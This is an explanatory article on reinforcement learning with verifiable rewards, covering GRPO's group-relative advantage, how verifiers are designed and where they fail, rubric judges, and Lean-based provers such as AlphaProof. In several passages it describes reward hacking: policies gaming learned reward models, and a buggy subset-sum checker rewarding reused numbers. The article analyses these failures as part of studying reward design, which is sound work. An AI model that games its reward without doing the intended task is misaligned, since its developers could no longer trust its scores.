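# Verifiable and adaptive environments for reinforcement learning on language models

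## How a language model is trained on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts resembling the successful ones become more likely. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand or write worked solutions for the model to copy. Laboratories first used the method for mathematics and programming. At the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" in making a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025). RLVR comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict internet text, and usually after some fine-tuning on example responses.

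The environment is the program that sets the problems and scores the answers. The verifier, or checker, is the part that does the scoring. Following one training step from the prompt to the updated model is the easiest way to see how both affect the finished model.

### Rollouts, rewards and the policy gradient

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It generates a response by repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at one problem, including any reasoning the model writes before its final answer.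 The environment returns a number for each rollout, the reward r. In the simplest case, r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The policy's pass rate on a problem is the share of its rollouts that the checker accepts.

Training tries to raise the average reward. For one prompt, summing over all possible responses y, that average is

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y)

Changing the model's parameters changes the probabilities and leaves r(y) alone. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the direction of steepest improvement is

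∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log π(y | x)

This sum covers too many possible responses to compute in full, but it is an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so a few rollouts are enough to estimate it. In a policy-gradient update, the algorithm finds the small parameter change that would make each rollout's response more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. A reward of 1 pushes a response's probability up, while a response with reward 0 contributes nothing to the update but still tends to lose probability, because probabilities must sum to one and the rewarded responses have gained.

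The formula contains no derivative of the reward r, so r can come from an ordinary program that is not differentiable, such as a string comparison or a compiler.

The gradient in supervised fine-tuning, the older way of teaching a model a task, has the same form. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the gradient of many training methods as a coefficient times ∇log π. In supervised fine-tuning, people select the responses and the coefficient is always 1, so the model learns to imitate all of them equally. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses and the coefficient depends on the reward.

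The raw reward is a poor coefficient. If seven of eight rollouts on an easy problem are right, the update raises the probability of those seven solutions but does not directly lower the probability of the one that failed. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy could expect on that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the response makes the estimate of the update less noisy without changing its average, since ∇log π averages to zero under the policy's own probabilities. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the long-standing default, gets its baseline from a second network called a value model. This network is typically about as large as the policy and needs comparable memory and computation. The prediction is also difficult, because the network must estimate at every token a reward that arrives only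 at the end.

### The group-relative advantage

*DeepSeekMath* did away with the value model. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

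If two of eight rollouts on a problem are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the standard deviation is σ = √((2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a muddled step inside a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

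The size of a group's update to the model depends on how mixed the group is. If q is the share of correct rollouts and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is √(q(1 − q)). The averaged update then works out to σ times the result of subtracting the average direction that favours the wrong rollouts from the average direction that favours the correct ones. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that the gradient's size scales with the standard deviation of the reward.

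| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Weight of the group's update (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single success among eight attempts has a large effect on the update, as does a single failure. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division by σ. The weight of the group's update then becomes q(1 − q), which is 0.19 for the group with two correct rollouts, so very easy and very hard problems count for relatively less.

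The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for the design of environments. If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0), so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Such a set of rollouts is called a zero-variance group, and its rewards provide no learning signal. Eight correct solutions may differ a good deal in elegance or rigour, but the algorithm can't learn from those differences if the checker returns 1 for each solution. If p is the pass rate and G is the group size, a group has zero variance with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, according to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). Even at a pass rate of one in four, about a tenth of groups of eight therefore provide no signal.

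*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls this property "a natural curriculum", because learning concentrates on problems at the edge of the policy's ability. The term seems generous, since GRPO does not choose its problems. It generates a full set of rollouts for every problem it receives, including those that turn out to provide no learning signal.

Real implementations add two restraints. Clipping limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the probability of any token, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Clipping matters because laboratories often make several updates from one batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, to train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions for 16 successive updates, each portion holding 16 rollouts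 for each of 32 questions. By the last update, the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the responses. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

### Why laboratories moved towards checkers

The reward can also come from a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's rollouts. Because it can score any kind of response, including poems, apologies and proofs, it became the standard tool for making chat models pleasant to use.

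A reward model only approximates human judgement, and with enough training the policy will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Earning the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Karpathy complained in August 2024, in a passage that Willison also quotes, that RLHF cannot run for long before the model learns to game the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same reason for keeping neural reward models out of its reasoning training, and adds that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. It shows a run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because a helpfulness reward does not measure programming skill, and some of the loss could be an ordinary trade-off between the two aims.

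A more direct comparison comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining. Its reward was 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise, and its training set held about 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with checkable constraints. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the checker's reward worked better alone than with a reward model's score added, which also made the results noisier. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the model with 8 billion parameters and stayed at 93.5% for the one with 70 billion. *Tulu 3* still used a learned reward model, because it trained with PPO and got its best results by starting the value model from a reward model's weights.

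Cost was another reason to use checkers. Gupta and Joshi note that they are cheap to run and need no human annotators, though most of their survey is about the errors that checkers make. Many tasks, however, have no checker. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests when training the final DeepSeek-R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

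By 2022, researchers were training language models on the models' own correct answers, and by 2024 they were also using feedback from executed code. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024 but still used a learned reward model. Willison dates the wave of "reasoning" models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. *Tulu 3* introduced the term RLVR in November 2024. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and made RLVR popular. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi wrote that RLVR underlay most open reasoning models.

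### From a single question to a working computer

An environment can be very small. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates a list of numbers, prompts the policy to sort it, and compares the response with the output of a sorting program. The episode ends after one response. A mathematics question with a stored answer works the same way, except that the response is compared with the stored answer.

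In environments at the other end of the range, the policy acts many times before it receives any reward. Chris Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. In one of their examples, the policy gets a software repository with a failing test suite and the tools to work on it, and the checker runs the tests at the end. In another, the policy must click and type its way through a simulated copy of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates. Some people in the industry would not call a mathematics question an environment, since the model needs no tools to answer it.

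*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), defines an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the policy, a rule for how actions change the state, what the policy observes, and a reward. A single question has one state and one action, the response. For the repository, the state includes the files, each edit or command changes it, and the policy chooses its next action based on its past actions and observations. A rollout is then the whole exchange, and GRPO can compare eight exchanges by their final rewards just as it compares eight answers to an arithmetic problem.

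In supervised training, the dataset contains both the questions and the responses to imitate, so it largely determines what the model can learn. In RLVR, the policy writes its own responses, but people still supply the problems, the available actions and the scoring rule, which are all part of the environment. The advantages are zero if the problems are too easy or too hard, and the update reinforces the wrong behavior if the scoring rule rewards it. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes from its results that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. According to The Decoder, Karpathy places environments in a sequence with the internet text used for pretraining and the question-and-answer data used for fine-tuning, and considers building a large, varied and high-quality collection of them the main challenge.

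Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that training uses around $2,400 of computation per task. On those figures, training on a badly made task wastes more money on computation than the task cost to build.

Li and colleagues argue that environments can do things that datasets cannot, chiefly match the difficulty of their problems to the policy as it improves. Many environments do not do this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned from a fixed collection of questions, which its training run went through about 1.6 times.

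## What makes an environment verifiable

A verifiable environment produces problems and scores responses without human help. Zeng and colleagues define it as a tuple E = (I, P, R). The input template I is the fixed wording of the task, with gaps for the details. The problem generator P is a program that fills the gaps at random, and the verifier R is a program that scores the response. In their sorting environment, the template holds the instruction to sort, the generator picks the numbers, and the sorting program is part of the verifier. A whole number d sets the difficulty, in this case by controlling the length of the list. Each draw of parameters p gives one instance, with its own prompt and scoring function Rₚ, which turns a response o into a reward Rₚ(o).

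Tasks with many steps need the longer definition, which includes states, actions and observations. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as E = (S, A, O, T, R, s₀), where T is the rule for how actions change the state and s₀ is the starting state. In one example, the task is to "put a clean mug on the desk" in a simulated house. The policy can open a drawer or pick up the mug, and it receives descriptions of the room. R scores the result by checking the house itself, so the policy gets no reward for just writing that it has moved the mug.

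### Five conditions on the reward

Under both definitions, a verifier could return random numbers. A reward useful for training has to meet five conditions: a program computes it, the same response always gets the same score, scoring takes little compute, the policy's own assessment of its response does not affect the score, and a high score means that the policy has done the intended task.

Repeatability matters because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. If eight equally good responses get different scores by chance, the update reinforces the ones that scored higher. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) test repeatability by running the generator twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, and comparing the results. They need such tests because a language model writes the environments in their system, EvoEnv.

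Scoring a response has to take little compute because training requires scoring so many. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires that checking a response take far less compute than generating one. If each check took a minute, checking a single batch of 8,192 rollouts, the size DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would take about 137 hours of machine time.

Shi and colleagues point out that a policy can affect its reward only through its response if the code fixes the reference answer and the scoring rule in advance.

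Anyone can check these four conditions by reading and running the code. Faithfulness to the intended task is harder to establish. *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds tasks for models that operate graphical interfaces, requires the verifier to return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a reference state in which the task is complete. A program can confirm both, but a verifier that passes both checks may still test for the wrong thing. For example, if the task is to email a report to Anna and the verifier only checks for a new message in the "sent" folder, it passes both checks but would also return 1 for an empty email to Bob. *UI-Mate* therefore has a separate stage that looks for mismatches between verifier and instruction.

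No program can certify that a verifier fully matches the intended task. It would need a precise statement of the task to compare the verifier with, and a person would have to judge whether that statement matched the intention. Even Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can confirm only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement expresses the mathematician's question. Tests and code reviews can expose particular mismatches, but passing them is only evidence that the verifier matches the task.

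### Why checking can be easier than solving

An environment can judge a policy reliably only if it has some advantage over the policy. The solve–verify asymmetry is the gap between how hard a problem is for the policy to solve and how hard the solution is for the environment to check. Shi and colleagues describe two forms of this asymmetry.

Some problems are easy to solve with code but hard to reason through in words. Sorting 200 numbers takes one line of Python, but a language model that writes out the sorted list token by token must avoid dropping or repeating any of them. The same is true of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. A program can fill in a thousand cells correctly, but a model that works through the table in text can get one cell wrong and so make every cell that depends on it wrong too.

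This advantage exists only because the policy is not allowed to run code. Zeng and colleagues adapted many of their environments from programming contests, but they ask the policy to work out the output for a particular input rather than write a program. They compare this to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when a calculator would be faster. The point of the exercise is the reasoning, since nobody needs the output itself, such as a sorted list.

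Other problems are hard to solve but easy to check. To make a Sudoku puzzle, the generator fills in a complete grid and blanks out some cells. The verifier only has to check the rows, columns and boxes, so the environment does not need a solver. For antiderivatives, the generator writes down a function, differentiates it by mechanical rules, and gives the policy the derivative to integrate. Integration often takes ingenuity, but a program can check an answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the function in the question.

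In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a program can also solve that quickly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) connects these classes to kinds of training task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that any checker can be turned into a solver that proposes candidates and tests each one, so the gap between solving and checking is the computation needed for the search.

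Many tasks are as hard to verify as to do, or harder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) adds that code may be fairly easy to write but very hard to prove free of security flaws.

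Wei counts adding two 900-digit numbers as a task with almost no asymmetry between solving and checking, since a person checking the sum has to redo the addition. The task would still make a good environment, because a computer can add the numbers instantly. Wei compares the effort of solving and checking for the same person, but in an environment a language model solves the task and a program checks the answer.

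If the checker is a language model, that advantage disappears, leaving only the difference in difficulty between solving the problem and checking it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of their own and other models' solutions. Relative to how well models solved the tasks, they were better at checking Sudoku, competition mathematics and 3SAT, a logic puzzle about making many short conditions true at once. They were not better at checking matrix multiplication or factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A program can check a matrix product with Freivalds's algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. This is much faster than redoing the multiplication and catches an error with high probability after a few repeats.

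### A subset-sum environment in small numbers

Shi and colleagues print the code for a complete environment in which the policy must pick numbers from a list that add up to a target. They call the solution "planted" because the generator starts from it and builds the problem around it. At difficulty d, the list has 8 + 4d numbers, so it has eight at difficulty 0. The numbers below are illustrative.

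1. The generator decides how many numbers the planted solution will have, from two up to half the list. Suppose it picks three.
2. It draws three numbers between 1 and 50, say 7, 19 and 32. Their sum, 58, becomes the target.
3. It draws five more numbers as distractors, say 4, 11, 23, 40 and 45, and shuffles all eight together.
4. The template turns the result into a prompt: choose numbers from 23, 7, 45, 19, 4, 32, 11, 40 that add up to exactly 58.

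The verifier adds up the numbers in the response and checks that none appears more often than in the list.

| Response | Sum | Available in the list? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 19, 32 | 58 | Yes | 1 |
| 7, 11, 40 | 58 | Yes | 1 |
| 4, 11, 45 | 60 | Yes | 0 |
| 4, 7, 7, 40 | 58 | No, there is only one 7 | 0 |

The eight numbers allow 255 selections, and exactly two of them work. The generator planted one and created the other by accident. A verifier that compared responses with the stored solution would reject 7, 11, 40, which is a false negative.

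Suppose the programmer had forgotten the check on repeated numbers. The verifier would still use little compute, give repeatable results, and not rely on the policy's judgment of its own answer. It would give 1 to the planted solution and 0 to an empty response, and reject most random alterations of the solution because they change the sum. But it would also accept 4, 7, 7, 40, even though 7 is repeated. Someone could find this error by comparing the code with the prompt, or a policy could find it by trial and error and be rewarded for reusing numbers.

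The difficulty setting also has a weakness, because it lengthens the list without making the numbers larger. At difficulty 5, the list has 28 numbers and more than 268 million possible selections, but each number is at most 50, so no selection can add up to more than 1,400. On average, more than 190,000 selections share each possible sum, and many targets have a huge number of solutions. A program can also solve such problems quickly by keeping a table of the sums it can reach. Subset-sum is among the hardest problems in NP, but the hard instances involve large numbers. A generator that increased the size of the numbers along with the length of the list would preserve the asymmetry better.

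### Answer keys, reward models, judges and votes

A coded check like this one is not the only automatic source of reward.

| Source of reward | Basis of the score | Repeatable? | Independent of the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded check | The rules of the task | Yes | Yes |
| Answer key | A stored answer | Yes | Yes |
| Learned reward model | Predicted human preference | Yes | Yes, while its weights stay fixed |
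| Language-model judge with a rubric | The judge's reading of each criterion | Not always | Only if the judge is a separate model |
| Majority vote | The policy's most common answer | No | No |

An answer key requires somebody to solve each problem in advance so that a program can compare answers. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes tasks that anyone can check as given, such as a coding task that comes with its tests, from tasks that need privileged information to check, such as a competition problem with a known answer. Both can supply a verifiable reward, but an answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems with answers, cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 GPU hours to build.

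A learned reward model with fixed weights also meets the first four conditions. It is a program, it is repeatable, it takes fairly little compute, and it does not use the policy to produce its scores. Its weakness is faithfulness, since its scores are predictions of what people would prefer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that reward models, language-model judges and even human raters all fail if the policy optimizes hard enough against them. It cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while the true quality of the responses peaked and then fell.

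*Proof-Carrying Cognition* also simulates a milder problem, in which a judge's errors are random. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 responses achieves only about half the improvement that a perfect judge would. A policy in training can do more damage because it can learn which errors raise its reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR, and says the only remaining failure is a wrong answer that passes the check. The faulty subset-sum verifier would have exactly this failure, so "only" understates the problem. A more modest advantage of coded checks is that people can read the rule, find the mistake and correct it, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

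A language-model judge usually scores responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, the judge gives a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum

s(x, y) = Σ wₖ · J(y | x, rₖ)

where J is the judge's score for response y on criterion rₖ, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. They used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge a policy with 1.7 billion. Other methods drop the separate judge and let the policy score its own responses against the rubric, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). The policy's opinion then determines its reward.

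Majority voting has the same problem, though it uses no rubric. The policy answers a question several times, and every rollout that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15, which is correct. The update makes 12 more likely, so the next vote will probably be more lopsided. Shi and colleagues object to such rewards because they change as the policy changes. Voting helps as long as the policy is right more often than it makes any one mistake, but it can't correct an error that most of the rollouts share.

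### Hard cases

A program can verify answers to a Sudoku puzzle with several solutions by checking the completed grid against the rules. If it instead compares the grid with one stored solution, it will penalize some correct answers. The same puzzle can therefore have a faithful or an unfaithful verifier.

A bug-fixing task checked by tests comes close to meeting all five conditions. The tests are a program, they usually run quickly, and they do not depend on the policy's own assessment of its fix. But they are faithful only as far as they cover the behaviour that matters, so a fix can pass every test and still break something they don't cover.

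A program's speed is easy to measure, but the measurement varies with whatever else the machine is doing. The group-relative advantage can make this worse. If eight programs are equally fast and their measured times differ by 1% through chance, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns that noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in speed. An environment can instead count the instructions that the processor executes, or reward only improvements larger than the usual variation. It also has to check the output, because otherwise a program that does nothing would earn the highest reward.

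A program can score a forecast instantly once the event has happened, but a forecast that takes six months to settle is useless for a training run that lasts weeks. Environments can use past events instead if neither the model's training data nor its search tools reveal what happened. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A forecast of 70% may have been excellent even if the event did not happen, so the policy must be scored on many questions for luck to average out.

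A poem is partly verifiable. A program can count the lines and check the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary, but it has no rule for deciding whether the poem is good. Creative work should also be new, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, and a verifier in such domains gives only an approximate judgement of quality. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that where people disagree about the right verdict, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. For example, if 70 of 100 readers like a poem and 30 do not, any fixed verdict contradicts at least 30 of them.

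### Whether rubrics extend verifiability or abandon it

Researchers disagree about whether rubrics can provide verifiable rewards for tasks like the poem. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues that RLVR is a special case of its method. A rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, which checks whether the response matches the known answer, gives the usual reward of 0 or 1. Adding criteria extends the method to tasks where correctness depends on several factors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which rubrics improved training on verifiable tasks by penalizing faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

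The opposing view is that scoring a rubric with a language model removes what made the reward trustworthy. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* restricts verifiers to formally grounded domains, such as proofs, program execution and games. Kim and colleagues train with rubrics but call their tasks non-verifiable.

The mathematical argument for the first view correctly shows that both rewards can be written as a weighted sum, but this doesn't settle the dispute, which is about where the numbers in the sum come from. A rubric is verifiable if a program can check all its criteria, such as "the poem has 14 lines". A model has to judge a criterion like "the imagery is fresh", even if it is listed separately. Rubrics do make the judge's standard explicit, so people can inspect and correct it, and they may well give a better reward than one overall score. They extend reinforcement learning to more tasks, but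 the reward still depends on a model's opinion when a program can't check the criteria.

### The claim that AI masters checkable tasks first

Wei generalizes from the asymmetry to what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons.

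*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) makes a similar claim about jobs, arguing that traditional software automated tasks people could specify as explicit rules, while AI automates tasks they can verify. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the model can try again), efficient (it can try often) and rewardable (a program can score each attempt). Karpathy uses this to explain why models have progressed rapidly in mathematics and code but more slowly in creative and strategic work. Unlike Wei's fourth property, none of these three conditions requires the reward to be faithful.

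The evidence for these claims is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these were easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. If so, there are few of them to compare with, and the record of solved benchmarks can't show that AI learns verifiable tasks faster than others.

Laboratories also choose what to work on. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) revised his explanation to "verifiable" plus "labs care". His example is chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes much of this to the chess games that OpenAI added to the pretraining data, so the improvement came largely from imitation, even though chess is easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming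 and mathematics. Both subjects are easy to check, but laboratories have also deliberately targeted them, so the finding cannot separate the two explanations. Karpathy now thinks that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests a council of language-model judges for writing. This broader meaning of "verifiable" includes the rewards that *Proof-Carrying Cognition* excludes, and it makes the original claim harder to test.

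A good checker is not enough for learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that verifiable rewards are often less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare, so the main difficulty becomes finding any. For example, a single multiplication confirms the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, but a policy that never finds them gets a reward of 0 on every rollout, so all its groups have zero variance. Ranking the wrong answers by how close they came would help, but the product of two wrong guesses does not reveal how near either is to a true factor.

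## Proof assistants as a source of reward

An answer key works when the answer is a number or a short expression. Much of mathematics requires a proof instead, and one theorem can have many correct proofs, so no stored text can serve as the key. Expert readers also make mistakes when checking proofs. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) cites a 1994 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* that gave a negative answer to the Busemann–Petty problem, a question in geometry, in four or more dimensions. A 1999 paper proved that the answer in four dimensions is positive.

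A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks the proof of a theorem when both are written in its formal language. Many recent AI provers write their proofs for Lean, one such program. Its shared library, Mathlib, contained more than 250,000 theorems by December 2025, and a new proof can cite any of them.

### One theorem from prompt to reward

One exercise in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, defines an operation on positive integers by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. In Lean, the exercise can look like this:

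```
theorem exercise (op : ℕ → ℕ → ℕ)
    (rule : ∀ m n, 0 < m → 0 < n → op m n = m ^ n + n ^ m) :
    op 2 6 = 100 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. The first line introduces an unknown operation `op`, the second assumes the rule for positive m and n, and the third states the claim. The environment puts this text in the prompt, and the policy has to replace the placeholder `sorry` with a proof.

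Most Lean proofs are sequences of tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved (the goal) or add to the known facts. Three are enough here:

```
  have h := rule 2 6 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h
  exact h
```

The first tactic applies the rule to 2 and 6. The rule requires both numbers to be positive, which `norm_num`, a tactic for arithmetic, proves. This gives a new fact h, which states that op 2 6 = 2⁶ + 6². The second tactic works out 64 + 36, so h becomes op 2 6 = 100. This matches the goal, so the third tactic uses h to finish the proof.

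Lean turns these tactics into a fully explicit proof, a step called elaboration. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks the explicit proof against the theorem. Tactics can be complicated search programs with bugs, but the bugs do no harm as long as the kernel rejects any faulty proofs that result. If the kernel accepts the proof, the environment returns a reward of 1. A rollout containing only `norm_num` would get 0, because that tactic does not use the rule and cannot compute an unknown operation. A rollout that left `sorry` in place should also get 0, but the environment must enforce this, since Lean normally prints only a warning.

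This strictness can catch errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof drafted by ChatGPT that wrongly assumed a function never sent two inputs to the same output. Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, replaced the function with one that worked. The mathematicians discovered the error only after the formal proof was complete, and they had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to learn how Aristotle had fixed it.

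### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. The company announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

People have written too little formal mathematics to train a system like AlphaProof. Google DeepMind therefore used a fine-tuned Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a step called autoformalization (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). *AI for Mathematics* puts the number of resulting formal statements at 80 million, or about 80 per problem. The translations did not include proofs, so AlphaProof had to find them.

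According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the network that proposes tactics first learned by imitating human proofs from libraries such as Mathlib. Each training example paired the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic that the human author used next. The lectures list the network's size as 30 billion parameters, while *AI for Mathematics* lists it as 3 billion.

To find a proof, AlphaProof builds a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. The network generates tactics and estimates how promising each state is, and Lean computes the state that follows each tactic. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need a proof. The search then starts with the subgoal that looks hardest, because proving the others first would be wasted work if that one turned out to be impossible. For example, if one subgoal seems to need three more tactics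 and another seems to need twelve, the search starts with the second.

During training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and every verified result reinforced the network, which could then solve harder problems. Allowing disproofs helps when the translations are unreliable. A mistranslated statement is often false and so has no proof, but the network can still learn from disproving it.

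When a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the attempts form a zero-variance group and give the network nothing to learn from. AlphaProof therefore kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problem, tried to prove them, and reinforced the proofs it found until it could solve the original. If the problem concerned all whole numbers n, for instance, a variation might concern only even n, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. Such variations let the network learn from successes on problems close to the original.

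At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The combined score was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind reports that the systems needed up to three days for some problems, whereas human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. It also reports that people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the accuracy of automatic translation affected AlphaProof's training but not the problems it was given in the contest.

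### Formal provers in late 2026

By November 2026, provers had solved nearly every problem in PutnamBench, a set of 672 formal problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate mathematics competition. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh et al., 2026) describes a public service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and lets it revise its proofs using feedback from Lean. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems at an average cost of $0.17 each, including failed attempts. The table gives some of the results collected in *Eureka*.

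| System | Model | PutnamBench | IMO 2026 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | Its own, 32 billion parameters | 12.8% | – | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Closed | 86.5% | – | About $300 (outside estimate) |
| EUREKA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99.7% | 5 of 6 | $0.17 |
| EasyProver | Claude Fable 5 | 99.6% | 6 of 6 | – |
| HOA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 6 of 6 | – |
| NEAR AI | DeepSeek-V4 | 100%, with two statements repaired | – | $0.17 |
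| Aleph Prover | Closed | 100% | – | $74 |

Provers are also used in research. In another study that Ganguly and colleagues cite, an agent in the AlphaProof Nexus project resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A plain loop that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

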